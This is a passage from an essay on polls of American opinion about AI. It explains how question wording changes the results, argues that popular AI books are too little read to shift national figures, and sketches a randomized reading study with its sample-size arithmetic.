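| YouGov | June 2025, adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 43% very or somewhat concerned |

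The wording of a poll greatly affects how many people say AI will do more harm than good. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 44% expected more harm than good. A month later, Gallup found only 31%, mainly because it offered "equal amounts" as an answer and most people chose it. Next Big Idea Club's *Why We May Not Be Doomed After All*, which promotes Diamandis and Kotler's book, says nearly half of Americans believe AI is bad for humanity, but a pollster could get a much higher or lower figure by changing the answer options.

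80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. This doesn't necessarily mean they would accept a pause, because a question about speed alone leaves out the downsides of a slowdown. The second Gallup question is better on this point because it mentions slower development as a downside of safety rules.

YouGov's question measures how concerned people are. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, so the 43% does not measure how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone.

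### Why the polls can't show whether the books worked

Quinnipiac's figure for expected harm rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, which looks bad for authors who wanted to reassure the public. But the books have too few readers to move a national poll. Suppose that 500,000 American adults read at least one of them and that every reader switched from concerned to excited. There are about 270 million adults, so the national figure would move by

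500,000 ÷ 270,000,000 ≈ 0.2 percentage points.

Pew's margin of error is about 1.6 points, so its poll would not detect even this impossibly large success.

The timing also suggests that the books didn't change public opinion. In Pew's polls, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, before eight of the nine books came out, and has barely changed since. *We Are as Gods*, *AI for Good* and *Co-Existence* came out after Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll.

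Other events also affected opinion. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people in February 2026, and that its chief executive cited the abilities of "intelligence tools". Opinion might have fallen slightly further without the optimists' books, but polls cannot test this.

Not all the authors aimed to make people more optimistic. Mollick mainly wants readers to use AI well. A reader who learned to check its answers more carefully would be a success for him, even if she told a pollster she was now more concerned about AI.

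### A study that could measure the effect

To measure how these books affect readers, researchers could recruit people willing to read a book and randomly assign each of them *Superagency*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, or a book of similar length on an unrelated subject. Everyone would answer the same questions before reading, soon after finishing and a year later. News about AI would affect all three groups alike, so it would not explain differences between them.

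The follow-up matters because a change of mind may fade. Hormes and colleagues (2013) surveyed students who had read Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a critical book about American food, and students who had not. Their paper's title states the result, *Reading a Book Can Change Your Mind, but Only Some Changes Last for a Year*.

The questions for readers should match each author's aim. For *Superagency*, they would cover trust in AI companies and worry about giving AI control. For *Co-Intelligence*, a practical test of whether readers use AI better would be more informative than asking about their mood. Asking about support for safety rules would also be useful. After reading a plan for a temporary pause that also promised great prosperity, a Semafor columnist wondered whether optimism might promote AI safety better than fear. If so, a hopeful book could increase support for caution.

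Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

people, where p is the share who would give a certain answer anyway. If p is 50% and the book changes the answer of 5 people in 100, each group needs about 1,600 people. But many people don't finish books. If only 40% read the one they were sent, the difference between the groups shrinks from 5 points to 2, and each group needs about 10,000.

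Leaving out the people who didn't finish would bias the comparison, since those who finish *Superagency* probably already liked its message. Researchers should instead compare everyone they sent a book to, then divide the difference by the share who read it. In this example, 2 ÷ 0.4 gives the 5-point effect on readers.

The result would apply to people who volunteer to read an assigned book, who may be easier to persuade than those who buy one because they already agree with the author. It would also not measure influence through a few powerful readers. *Superagency* reached executives through McKinsey's report, whether or not it changed ordinary readers' minds. The best way to trace that kind of effect is still to look for documents that name the book.
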